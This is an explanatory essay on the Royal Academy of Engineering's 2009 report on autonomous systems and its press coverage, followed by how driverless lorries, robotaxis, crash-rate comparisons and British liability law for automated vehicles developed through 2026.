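# The Royal Academy of Engineering's 2009 Report on Autonomous Systems

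## How the report was made, what it argued and how the press presented it

In August 2009, the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national academy for engineering, published *Autonomous Systems: Social, Legal and Ethical Issues*, a 15-page report on machines that learn and act without a human operator. It concentrates on those that ordinary people were likely to encounter: self-driving road vehicles, homes that monitor older or ill occupants, and artificial companions, which are robots or programs meant to keep their users company. The Academy wanted government and the public to discuss these machines before they became common, and especially to decide who would be responsible for any harm they caused. Newspapers and trade magazines in Britain and abroad covered the report, and many wrongly presented it as a forecast that driverless lorries would be on the roads within ten years.

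### The Academy and its roundtable

The Academy began in 1976 as the Fellowship of Engineering, when 130 engineers met at Buckingham Palace, and it received its royal title in 1992, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *The Academy's history*. It is a charity funded by government, partnerships with companies and universities, and donations, and its advice is not binding. In an anniversary statement, the Royal Academy of Engineering (2026) counted more than 1,700 Fellows and 128 policy reports over fifty years. Around 2009, when the former BP chief executive Lord Browne was president, the Academy was also working on privacy, surveillance and the ethics of engineering, and the report on autonomous systems belongs with that work.

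The Academy's Engineering Ethics Working Group commissioned both a roundtable discussion and a report of it. The working group was a standing group of 14 people led by Richard Maudslay of the National Nuclear Laboratory. Its members came mostly from long-established branches of engineering. They included one person from Shell, one from the British Computer Society, two from the Jacobs engineering companies, and a senior barrister, John Uff. Of the 15 people who attended the roundtable, only Lambert Dopping-Hepenstal of BAE Systems, the defence and aerospace company, was also a member of the working group.

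Three participants came from defence: Dopping-Hepenstal, Mike Steeden of the government's defence laboratory, and William Bardo of a defence research centre devoted to autonomous systems. Ginny Clarke came from the Highways Agency, which ran England's motorways. Patrick Finley of Medimatron and Peter Gore of Newcastle University's Institute of Ageing and Health represented medicine and ageing, while Michael Wong of IBM and academics from York and Sussex represented computing. Two participants worked for the Academy. The appendix lists Chris Elliott, an engineer and lawyer, and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield separately as contributors, although Elliott also gave one of the presentations on which the report draws.

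Judging by the employers in that list, nobody came from an insurer, a vehicle manufacturer, a haulage firm, a trade union or an organisation of older people. The introduction names financial systems among the fields represented, but the list includes no bank. The lack of an insurer matters because the report relies on insurance at several points. It also states without qualification that vehicles with more autonomy would at present be "impossible to insure", which an insurer could have confirmed or disputed.

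Natasha McCarthy wrote the text from the presentations and discussions at the meeting, as she explained in a blog post also titled *Autonomous Systems* (McCarthy, 2009). She did not attribute opinions to named speakers, so readers cannot tell whether a given sentence records general agreement or one person's remark. The report, issued under the Academy's name, documents one expert meeting and makes recommendations. It presents no survey, trial or legal research of its own.

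### Four grades of control

The Academy classified machines by how much a human still does. In a controlled system, such as an ordinary car, a person has full or partial control. A supervised system, such as a programmed lathe, does what an operator has told it to do. An automatic system performs fixed functions without an operator. Lifts are an example, though early ones had operators. An autonomous system adapts, learns and can make "decisions", a word McCarthy kept in quotation marks. She gave no example of an autonomous system, and she described the whole scale as a continuum.

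The report uses a scale of autonomy because a system's autonomy affects who is responsible for it. With a lathe or a lift, one can usually identify an operator or designer who is responsible for how it works. People are still involved with a fully autonomous system, but it becomes unclear which of them should be held responsible for an injury.

This definition requires an autonomous system to learn, but much of what the report discusses does not need to. Of the vehicles it covers, McCarthy expected convoys of electronically controlled heavy lorries, now usually called platoons, to arrive soonest. A lorry that keeps a set distance from the one ahead and brakes on a signal carries out fixed functions, so it is automatic on the Academy's own scale. The same could be true of self-parking cars and even of the automated highway, where vehicles and infrastructure form one managed system and drivers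 no longer choose their speed, spacing or route. The monitored home fits the definition better, since McCarthy described one that learns its occupant's habits and detects departures from them. Second Life, an online world where people meet through digital figures, hardly fits, and McCarthy called it autonomous in the way that any society is.

The distinction between automatic and autonomous systems matters here because the case for the machines depended on their predictability. Dopping-Hepenstal told The Engineer, in a passage that a blog excerpted as *Autonomous machines prompt debate* (2009), that driverless lorries would have the Highway Code programmed into them and would be "much more predictable than trucks driven by humans". Will Stewart, a University of Southampton professor who had been at the roundtable, praised the machine for the same reason in a news story that circulated as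 *Driverless trucks and voice-activated pets could be commonplace by 2019* (2009): "it will always do the same thing". Those are the virtues of an automatic system. A machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory may do something different next year, and the hardest questions about blame arise only for machines of that kind. The same news story described the lorries as learning from their mistakes. McCarthy went some way towards reconciling predictability with learning. She wrote that an autonomous system's choices depend largely on its inputs and its past operation, so it would not be "impetuous" as a person can be. That is a reason to expect steadiness, but it does not make the machine predictable to somebody who has not seen the inputs.

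The Academy later dropped the learning requirement. Its *Innovation in autonomous systems* (2015), a summary of another event, classes a machine as autonomous if its next operation depends on the result of the last one or on conditions that it senses for itself. This definition includes aircraft autopilots and domestic washing machines. The 2015 summary lists the 2009 report as further reading but does not comment on the change.

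### Risk, override and public opinion

The Academy based its general argument on the observation that people accept a technology more readily when they can choose whether to have it and keep some control over its use. Risks imposed by others seem worse than risks people feel they control, and autonomous systems by their nature take control away, so hostile reactions were possible. People who accepted such machines on a battlefield would not necessarily accept them in everyday life.

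The Academy also thought that people wrongly compare these machines with perfection, rather than with the human-run systems they would replace. If a machine fails less often than a person, keeping it off the road or out of the operating theatre until it never fails does more harm than good. That arithmetic is hard to fault, but McCarthy left open whether machines should meet a higher standard than people, and how much higher. Two of the experts involved also gave a reason to think that the number of failures is not all that matters. Elliott acknowledged, in The Independent's *Call for debate on robot ethics*, that a robot surgeon which was better than a human one on most occasions might sometimes do something "that a human being would never be so stupid as to do". Stewart told the launch audience to expect a "yuk factor" when an autonomous surgeon went wrong, according to a New Scientist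 article that survives in excerpt as Experientia's *Are we ready for the Autonomous Age?*. If people care about the kind of mistake as well as the number, a lower failure rate alone will not win them over. Nor is that plainly irrational, because strange mistakes are harder to predict and guard against.

The Academy argued against the common assumption that a person should always be able to take over from an autonomous system. Operators panic and choose badly under stress, a few of them mean harm, and an override gives these people control. McCarthy weighed this against the certainty that autonomous systems will sometimes fail, and the likelihood that in very complex situations a person's broad experience will produce better judgement than a machine's narrow history, but she did not decide between the two sides. An override seems most dangerous when there are only seconds to act and most useful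 when the machine faces something new to it, but a real emergency often involves both.

This led to the recommendation that the public should have its say early, while designs and rules could still change. But McCarthy wrote that public opinion should not be the only criterion for directing research money, and that nobody should apply the precautionary principle "too liberally", by which she meant imposing a moratorium on any research where there was some evidence of concern. She pointed out that people had once objected to heart transplants, and to railways because trains killed people, and that both had gone ahead because of their benefits.

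In principle, one can consult the public early and still hold that its objections should rarely stop anything. A consultation can inform a decision without being a vote, and few people would want research grants allocated by opinion polls alone. The problem is what the Academy expected a consultation to lead to. McCarthy said engineers might either look harder at the research that worried people or address people's attitudes by explaining the research better. She did ask whether some lines of research should be abandoned if enough people objected, but she answered only with the history of transplants and railways, both of which succeeded. She discussed no technology that objectors had been right to stop, and by her own account the objectors to the railways had their facts right.

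The difficulty is sharper because the Academy started from the idea that consent matters because people resent risks they have not chosen. On that view, the case for precaution is strongest where the risk is imposed. The report's comparison with mobile phones, which people complain about but buy anyway, works well enough for someone who buys a robot pet, but not for a cyclist beside a driverless lorry, who has not chosen the risk. The two positions are therefore easy to reconcile for products that people buy for themselves and much harder to reconcile for vehicles on a shared road. To reconcile them there, the Academy would have had to say what consultation findings should change a plan, and it did not.

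### The ten-year forecast

The report gives no date for driverless lorries. It lists vehicle technologies in a likely order, from driver warnings to the automated highway, but without dates, and adds that the order is not fixed. Completely driverless cars might not make up much of the traffic "for some time", while lorry convoys were "potentially nearer the horizon". The only ten-year figure in the chapter on vehicles is an upper estimate of the time needed to replace those already on the road. McCarthy also judged that the technology for monitored homes and artificial companions was far closer than that for autonomous vehicles.

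The predicted dates came from Stewart. A blog post of 23 August 2009, *The Royal Engineering Society says* (2009), reproduces a news account of his remarks at the launch event. He said it looked as if the first fully automated vehicle would appear in ten years' time on mixed roads, where people and machines both drive. He added, "I think in ten years 30 per cent of trucks could be machine operated." In the story that circulated as *Driverless trucks and voice-activated pets could be commonplace by 2019*, he also expected that within 20 years robotic taxis could take a passenger to any destination.

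These statements seem inconsistent, because 30 per cent of lorries cannot be running without drivers in 2019 if the first fully automated vehicle appears on ordinary roads that year. Stewart may have meant something weaker by "machine operated", such as a place in an electronically controlled convoy. His figure is also hard to reconcile with the report's replacement rate. If a tenth of the fleet is replaced each year and nobody converts old lorries, reaching 30 per cent by 2019 would require three in ten new lorries to be automated from 2009 onwards, or every new lorry from about 2016. The blogger saw the problem at once and remarked that prototypes should then be on the road the following year. The words "I think" and "could" suggest that Stewart was offering a guess at a public event. He was one of 15 people at the roundtable, and the report does not endorse his number.

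Much of the press still attributed the ten-year guess to the Academy. Road Safety GB's *Driverless trucks by 2019* (2009), a summary of the Daily Mail's coverage for road-safety professionals, did so in its opening sentence. The Independent, using a New Zealand Herald story, first reported "as little as 10 years" as the Academy's view and later in the article as Stewart's. The Engineer's *Autonomous machines prompt debate* attributed the belief that autonomous transport was "maybe ten years off" to the report's authors. The Economist's column, reproduced in Innovation Toronto's *How real is the threat of autonomous technology?*, stated without attribution that driverless vehicles would be able to thread their way through traffic within ten years, and added that whether the public would see them on the highway was a political and legal matter. The blogger who doubted the number also credited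 it to the Academy in his heading, but got the Academy's name wrong.

The Independent, Road Safety GB and the Daily Mail story all called Stewart a "co-author", and The Independent called Elliott one too, so readers could easily mistake a co-author's prediction for the report's. McCarthy's blog post may have added to the confusion. She wrote that the deployment of driverless vehicles and smart homes was "likely to be imminent", a bolder claim than any she had made about cars in the report.

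Reporters who worked from the report's text avoided the error. The Register's *Scientists ponder rules and ethics of robo helpers*, published on 20 August, the day the report was released, is the most facetious of the articles, with jokes about how to scold a robot chauffeur that has run over one's granny, but it is also among the most accurate. It quotes the passages on human override, surgical robots and culpability at length and contains no ten-year forecast. *Automated Highways* (Laws, 2009), written for an American workplace-safety magazine, lists the vehicle technologies in the Academy's order and gives no years for them, although it opens by calling driverless delivery vehicles "not far from reality".

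Apart from the lorries, each outlet covered the topics that suited its readers. Digital Health, a news site for people in healthcare computing, wrote about patient monitoring, companion robots and the data they would collect. The Guardian discussed liability, the legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it, and interviewed Elliott about who would be responsible for a death. The Independent mentioned a military robot called EATR, which fuelled itself on organic matter and whose maker had just had to deny that it would eat human flesh. The report describes no such machine, and in it McCarthy complained that science fiction was warping public ideas about robots. The outlets also quoted Stewart differently. In The Independent, he wanted the public to think the matter through "before we start trying to imprison a truck", while Digital Health had "a robot" instead of "a truck".

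### Objections to the report

Gizmodo's *Who Is Responsible If A Robot Kills Someone?*, an article from the science-fiction and science site io9, complained that the Academy had reached no specific conclusion except that somebody should start dealing with the subject. This is a fair description of the legal and ethical parts. Each chapter ends in questions, and the general discussion closes with a list of them, including when an autonomous system is good enough and who should certify it. The Academy did recommend that government consider regulation of driverless vehicles early, that someone work out the law on data from monitored homes, and that programmers not be left to decide ethical issues by default. It did not say which body should do any of this work or by when. The Academy's defence would be that it had set out to start a debate, which is how Stewart described the purpose at the launch.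 That would answer a charge of failure, but it does not make the report more useful to an official who has to draft a rule.

By contrast, *Keeping the On/Off Switch* (2009), a commentary on a British bioethics site, called the report's questions "a little belated and redundant", because people had long lived contentedly with lifts, autopilots, thermostats and anti-lock brakes. The Academy's four grades of control help answer this objection. A lift is the Academy's own example of an automatic system, and the commentator's other examples mostly carry out fixed functions too, so public ease with them is weak evidence about machines that learn. The objection would have had more force under the Academy's looser 2015 definition. On monitored homes, though, the Academy largely accepted the complaint. McCarthy wrote that the technologies had "crept up on us" and that people were already using them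 before anyone had debated the ethics. The commentator did find the report valuable for the next generation of machines, which would deal with people more directly, and thought that society needed an ethics for the humans who use robots more than a code for the robots.

Sumit Paul-Choudhury asked in New Scientist on 21 August whether the debate was needed at all or would only hold back technologies with a lot to offer (the date is from The Kurzweil Library's *Are we ready for the Autonomous Age?*, 2009). The Academy had already argued in its report that missing rules were delaying such technologies. Without a legal framework, nobody could insure the more autonomous vehicles, and uncertainty over responsibility had kept adaptive surgical robots out of hospitals. Elliott made the same case to the Guardian, warning that unless people settled who was responsible "we deny ourselves the benefit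 of using this stuff".

That reply is good as far as it goes, but it is an argument for legislation, and a debate is only worth the delay if it leads to some. An insurer who cannot price cover for a driverless lorry is no better off after a year of public meetings that produce no rule. The Academy was still asking for public debate eleven years later. In 2020 the National Engineering Policy Centre, a partnership of engineering bodies that the Academy leads, called for more public involvement before anyone deployed new autonomous systems. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Engineering Policy Centre identifies challenges for the development of autonomous systems* announced the briefing that made this call. A follow-up paper on transport was released with the Academy's *How safe is safe enough?*, a news release that opens with a call for "honest public debate" on driverless cars, delivery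 drones and uncrewed ships.

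## Driverless vehicles: the forecasts and what happened

The Academy's chapter on road vehicles described control passing gradually from the driver to the car, and then from the car to whoever managed the road. By late 2026, cars with nobody in the driver's seat were carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and some lorries in Texas were running without a driver, but most of this came about in a way the Academy had not described.

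### The steps to the automated highway

In the Royal Academy of Engineering's report, McCarthy set out four steps. First, cars would warn their drivers of danger and leave the response to them. Next, cars would respond to some dangers and park without the driver. Cars would then exchange information with each other and with the road's operator, so that two cars travelling too close together could avoid a collision. The last step, "the ultimate vision", was the automated highway.

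McCarthy saw two routes to a single traffic system. Government could set up central control and make vehicles obey it. Or drivers could buy warning and collision-avoidance devices for their own benefit, as they had bought satellite navigation, until most cars could communicate. Government would then set standards and join the cars into one system. The routes differ in who pays first, but both end with the state running traffic. In 2009 the British government had chosen not to legislate and was leaving growth to the market. McCarthy thought the time for a common approach might be near, and suggested starting with speed control.

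She called the obstacle a chicken-and-egg relationship. Equipment that lets a central system control a car is of little use to its buyer until the road has such a system, and road operators have little reason to build one until many cars carry the equipment. The market route only partly solves this problem. A collision-warning device is useful to its first buyer, but a car that can send messages gains nothing until other cars can receive them.

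McCarthy also worried about people who kept their old cars. Because cars are replaced slowly, an automated highway would have to cope for years with vehicles that had outdated equipment or none. Without retrospective legislation for older cars, their drivers would be barred from some routes, and she asked whether that was fair. Trains are easiest to automate on a metro with a single operator and harder to automate on British railways, where different companies own the track and the trains. She expected roads full of privately owned cars to be harder still.

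The early steps came much as she described. Alan Stevens of the transport research company TRL wrote in *Autonomous Vehicles*, an Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) briefing from the early 2010s, that some cars already offered adaptive cruise control, help with parking and systems to make collisions less severe. Engineers had also demonstrated cars on British roads that exchanged data to keep their spacing. But opinion had moved away from the automated highway. American researchers had concluded more than ten years earlier that automated vehicles needed their own roads. Stevens wrote that most people in Europe now assumed such vehicles would have to use ordinary roads in ordinary traffic.

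### Platoons

McCarthy saw platoons as the nearest prospect, and a European project called SARTRE (Safe Road Trains for the Environment) tested them with lorries and cars together. The engineering company Ricardo led the project, Volvo took part, and the European Commission funded it.

A professional driver in a lorry or bus led each platoon and took responsibility for it. The vehicles behind steered, accelerated and braked automatically, so their drivers could read or watch a film. Before the first test cars were ready, What Car?'s *Cars will drive themselves in ten years* reported that six to eight vehicles would travel together, and that when one left for its exit the others would close the gap.

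The team built five vehicles, a lead lorry followed by another lorry and three cars, and ran them on test tracks and public motorways. It identified a potential energy saving of 10 to 20 per cent, according to the IET briefing. The engineers also simulated how large the gaps between vehicles should be, how long joining and leaving would take and how a platoon would affect traffic at motorway junctions. Their safety analysis covered technical faults, misunderstandings by drivers and attacks on the system. The tests were good evidence that a platoon can work on an unmodified motorway, but much weaker evidence about daily use, because the saving lasts only while the vehicles stay together.

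Platooning also has a small chicken-and-egg problem, because a car equipped to follow needs an equipped leader going the same way at the same time. SARTRE's engineers had to develop a separate system to help drivers find a leader, and they never fully integrated it into the vehicles. SARTRE also kept a driver in every vehicle, so a similar platoon of lorries would save hauliers fuel but not wages. The companies now trying to sell driverless freight have instead automated individual lorries.

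### Driverless lorries

Texas is the main testing ground. Mogg (2026) reported in October, in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, that some autonomous lorries there share the roads with other traffic and have no backup driver aboard. Aurora Innovation, which makes a driving system for heavy lorries, had covered 440,000 miles with its autonomous vehicles by June 2026 (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026). Hirschbach Motor Lines, an American freight carrier, has agreed to buy 500 lorries equipped with the system. Roush, which manufactures them, hoped to reach a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). Volvo and its partners have also launched a service in Texas (FleetOwner, *Autonomous notes*, 2026).

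California is at an earlier stage. Aurora and its competitor Kodiak obtained the state's first permits to test autonomous lorries in August 2026, days after the Teamsters, the union that represents many American lorry drivers, sued to have the rules repealed. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) describes the dispute.

Britain alone has several hundred thousand heavy lorries, so if 30 per cent had been machine-operated by 2019, as Stewart guessed, the country would have had more than 100,000 driverless lorries. In 2026, in a far larger country, the leading company's big order is for 500. The forecast was wrong by orders of magnitude, not just a few years early. Paxton, who is hopeful about the industry, called it "a graveyard of failed startups" in the early 2020s and saw only "signs of life" in 2026.

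He also explained that people keep expecting lorries to come first because driving a known route along a highway looks easy to automate. McCarthy's order rested on a similar intuition, but so far cars in cities have done much better than lorries.

### The robotaxi

The IET briefing contains a good account of the approach that succeeded. Paul Newman, whose group at the University of Oxford was fitting out an electric Nissan Leaf, described a car that depended on nothing outside itself. A laser in its bumper scanned a vertical plane and measured the distance to whatever the light struck. As the car moved forward, these measurements built up the shape of the street. Hundreds of times a second, a computer compared that shape with a model recorded on an earlier trip to work out where the car was. A person taught the car a route by driving along it. A separate detector looked for obstacles and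 alerted the driver. If the driver did not respond, the car planned a way round or stopped.

Newman wanted no buried cables or special roads. His car could use satellite positioning and messages from other vehicles as extra information, but it had to work without them. He proposed to "let cars drive themselves in some of the places, some of the time", with no government intervention, and to add more places as the technology improved. He admitted that this was controversial, and his own car had driven itself for only hundreds of kilometres.

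A robotaxi works on the same principle. It carries its own sensors and maps, uses existing streets and stays within an area its operator has chosen, so it is useful even if it is the only one on the street. It also has to cope with cars of every age, so nobody has had to ban older ones.

Robotaxis avoided the difficulty of private ownership too. When one company runs a fleet, it can maintain all the cars and decide when to change their software, much as a metro operator does with its trains. McCarthy's comparison with railways suggested this arrangement, but she assumed that individuals would still own the cars. Her report also mentions contests held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which vehicles had completed long and complex courses with no driver control. She took them as a sign that robotic vehicles were closer than people thought, but her sequence did not include a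 car that drove itself without help from the road.

Her caution about numbers has held up better, because fully driverless cars are still not a significant share of traffic. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported in November that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides more than half a million rides a week. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, according to Waymo's published figures. That total, built up over years, is less than 0.01 per cent of the 3.2 trillion miles that vehicles covered in the United States in 2022 alone.

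### The safety figures

Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It starts with the crash reports that American law requires from companies running automated vehicles. It counts every crash involving contact with one of its driverless cars in which somebody reported an injury, whoever was at fault, and divides by the miles driven, which gives 0.67 crashes per million miles.

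To calculate the human figure, Waymo's researchers start with police records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles on the kinds of street that Waymo's cars use. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, which is the fair rate to compare with a single company's fleet. The researchers then give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes. Finally, they raise the human figure because, by a federal estimate, 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This gives 3.77 per million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal paper by Waymo's researchers, used the same general method on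 an earlier 56.7 million miles.

The last adjustment is the easiest to question, since the share of unreported crashes may vary from city to city. Without it, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to about 74 per cent. The researchers made no such adjustment for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo had roughly three of these against an expected 58, a reduction of 95 per cent. Waymo does not separate deaths from serious injuries in these results, so they are weak evidence about deaths alone.

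The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Its study, *Rise of the machines*, covered four cities and counted crashes that a person would normally report to the police, which researchers identified by reading descriptions of individual crashes. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile, according to the IIHS announcement *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often.

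Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars crashed 76 per cent less often than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent less often in San Francisco. In Austin they crashed slightly more often, though the sample was small. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco was its best city, with a 90 per cent reduction. The two studies counted different types of crashes and used different benchmarks, so they do not contradict each other. In dense traffic, the cars may be much better at avoiding injuries than at avoiding minor collisions.

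London Assembly's *How safe are robocabs* noted sceptics' objections that robotaxis have driven too few miles and that comparisons with human drivers are not like for like. The objection about mileage is now weak for injuries, as Waymo's cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected. The objection about comparisons still has some force, because the human drivers include drunk and exhausted ones, Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities has much snow. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles change constantly, so data from old miles may not reflect how the present car performs.

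The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had problems in 2026. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In San Francisco another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. Similar incidents in May had led to corrections, but the department said that the cars had kept entering construction zones. The company said that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and its cars continued to operate on city streets.

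McCarthy expected automation to come first on managed highways, but robotaxis drove on city streets first and have struggled with roadworks on freeways. These incidents give some support to her third step, because a reliable message from the road's operator that a lane was closed might have kept the cars out of it. Newman was right that a car can drive without such messages, but they can still be useful.

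### London

Since 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve have carried paying passengers in London in self-driving cars with a licensed driver in the front seat. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that this driver must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey. Transport for London, the capital's transport authority, approved the trial for a year with up to 15 vehicles, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). A service with no driver needs a different permit, which has been available since May. By 4 September, no operator in London had completed the first stage of applying for one.

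Press coverage blurred the difference, as it had blurred the Academy's forecast in 2009. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) used "robotaxi" for a car that had a driver in it, and The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026), a New York Times story, added "driverless" in its headline.

National government issues the permit for a driverless service, but Transport for London must consent. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) examined what Transport for London should consider before consenting. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex roads, and it heard of cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres. Its doubt is reasonable, because Waymo's results differ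 greatly even between American cities. Only results from London can settle the question, and a supervised trial of 15 cars will produce few crashes of any kind.

McCarthy worried that drivers of old cars would be excluded, and the committee also found people at risk whom she had not considered. The vehicles on trial in London cannot take wheelchairs, and the operators plan to remove the driver who might help an older or disabled passenger. Private hire drivers told the committee that they feared for their livelihoods, but the Academy's chapter on vehicles does not discuss drivers' jobs.

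### Ten years, again

After Stewart, the ten-year forecast appeared again in a *What Car?* headline about SARTRE, although the article gave a date only for the first test cars. Stevens thought that autonomous driving on public highways "could become acceptable within the next ten to fifteen years", although he also called the timetable unclear. His forecast has come true in some American cities but not yet in London.

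Other forecasts were too cautious. In 2018 the London Assembly's Transport Committee predicted that driverless cars would not be on the road until the 2030s at least (Local Transport Today, *Driverless cars won't be on the road until the 2030s*, 2018). Eight years later the committee called them "potentially a very imminent prospect" for the capital. A forecast's accuracy depends heavily on which event it predicts. "Driverless vehicles in ten years" can mean the first driverless car in a favourable city, a service in London or a third of all lorries being driverless, and these may be decades apart.

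### Public acceptance

McCarthy expected people to resist giving up control of their cars, and asked whether doing so would feel any different from boarding a train. That question arises less with robotaxis, because taxi passengers would not be driving anyway.

GB News' *London watchdog investigates robotaxi plans amid public safety concerns* reported a survey by the vehicle-data company HPI in which almost four in five Londoners said they would not feel comfortable travelling in a driverless vehicle, and only 21 per cent said they trusted the technology. This is some evidence against the Academy's view that people accept a risk more readily when they can choose it, because nobody has to use a robotaxi and most of those questioned were still uneasy. But it is only one company's survey, and few Londoners could have tried a driverless vehicle.

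Waymo provides half a million rides a week, which shows that a service can grow without winning over the majority. Whether riding changes anyone's mind is still unclear, since the people who book a driverless car were probably the least worried to begin with. A researcher would have to question the same people before and after a journey to find out. London's present service is poorly suited to such a study because passengers can see a driver with hands ready near the wheel.

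McCarthy left open how safe the cars must be, and that question is equally unsettled. The London committee reported that the public wanted greater reassurance about driverless vehicles, and Reimer told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they were to expand. Taken literally, that means at least ten times safer. By Waymo's figures, its cars meet that standard for serious injuries, where they are about twenty times safer than people, but they are only five to six times safer for injuries of all kinds. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways over incidents that had injured nobody.

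## Who answers for harm done by an autonomous machine

A regulator can take driverless cars off the road without deciding who was at fault, but a person injured by a machine needs someone to claim against. In 2009, the Academy doubted that the law could always provide someone.

### The surgical robot and the responsibility gap

In the Royal Academy of Engineering's report, McCarthy wrote that the law required a human to be responsible for any automated or autonomous system. For an autonomous system, that person could be the designer, manufacturer, programmer or user.

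McCarthy's hardest case was a surgical robot that had "genuinely learnt from past use". Such a robot might do something that its designer had not intended, its programmer had not written and the surgeon had not chosen. She wrote that nobody could attribute its failure to any one person, and asked whether that meant no one was responsible. She also suggested that people with autonomous prostheses, such as implants to support memory, might not be legally responsible for their own actions.

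When several people have contributed to an injury, courts can divide the cost among them. It is harder to decide who should answer for harm done by a machine when everyone involved took reasonable care.

McCarthy also overstated how much the law depends on having a human to hold responsible. An injured person can sue a company, and under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. But the Act is poorly suited to robots that learn. The injured person must prove the defect, it is uncertain whether software alone counts as a product, and the manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

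In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know what it will do and control it. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning, so he thought it unjust to hold either of them responsible. Society would have to give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which they do harm and it seems nobody can fairly be blamed.

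The developers of an automatic system, such as a lorry that follows another in a platoon, are responsible for whatever it does because its software only follows rules they wrote. This argument is weaker for a learning system, because its developers wrote the procedure for learning and may have little idea what behaviour will result. They still decided how much the machine could change after its sale, how to test it and whether to sell it. Someone who knowingly releases an unpredictable machine can be responsible for taking that risk.

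Developers can also narrow the gap. Companies that make driverless cars generally train the software before release and then send out new versions, so they can test what each car is running. A surgical robot that changed its own technique from one patient to the next would fit Matthias's description much better.

His argument is more convincing about who is to blame than about who should pay. English law already makes the keeper of a dangerous wild animal pay for injuries it causes, even without proof of carelessness. Few people find this unjust, since the keeper chose to have the animal and can buy insurance. Parliament could do the same for machines, and has largely done so for road vehicles.

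### Insurance and delay

Elliott and McCarthy both thought unsettled liability would keep useful machines off the market. McCarthy said the obstacle in surgery was that the surgeon usually takes responsibility when something goes wrong.

Her claim that highly autonomous vehicles were "impossible to insure" makes sense for ordinary motor policies. *The road ahead*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explained that these traditionally covered damage caused by the driver's fault, whereas an accident involving an automated vehicle is more likely to result from a fault in the vehicle. Such a policy is of little use to somebody hit by a driverless car. But "impossible" was too strong for tests, since companies have run many trials in Britain under existing law, with insurance and with a driver or operator who remained responsible, according to the government guidance *Automated passenger service permits*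 (2026).

Later events only partly support Elliott. American robotaxi companies began carrying passengers under ordinary accident law. Britain has had a clear rule on who pays since 2021, yet in October 2026 the London Assembly Transport Committee found that no fully driverless passenger service had started in Europe. Uncertain liability may well deter a surgeon or a small manufacturer, but a company as rich as Alphabet can bear the risk itself.

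### The 2018 Act: the insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for deaths, injuries and most damage to property, whether or not anyone was careless. People inside and outside the vehicle can claim. A vehicle is "driving itself" if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. The rule covers only vehicles on a list kept by the transport secretary.

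The insurer may then recover what it paid from anyone else who was liable to the injured person, such as the manufacturer of a defective car. It can refuse to cover policyholders' own injuries if they altered the software against the policy's terms or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. In those cases it must still pay other injured people, but can reclaim the money from the policyholder as far as the policy allows.

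The 2018 Act closes the responsibility gap for the victim by making the insurer pay. If no manufacturer, programmer or owner turns out to be liable, the insurer bears the loss and can spread it across its customers' premiums. The victim must still show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident. This could be hard to settle if a car braked as well as any car could and still hit someone who had run into the road.

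Insurance Times reported that insurers wanted more detail on liability so that they could develop policies and price them fairly.

### The 2024 Act: the company takes the driver's place

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who must keep a self-driving vehicle safe and who answers for its driving. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or the developer of its driving system. The entity has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle fit to drive itself, and must be competent, reputable and financially sound.

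A person in the driving seat while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives. This immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, parking illegally and walking away, or tampering with the system so that it works where it isn't authorised. It also ends if the car signals the user to take over and a set period runs out. The period must be long enough for the user to prepare, and the car must respond safely if the user does nothing. This partly answers McCarthy's worry about human override, because safety does not depend on a startled person making a good decision in seconds.

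If a vehicle can travel with nobody in a position to drive, a licensed operator must detect problems on the journey and respond to them. Using such a vehicle without a licensed operator will be a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

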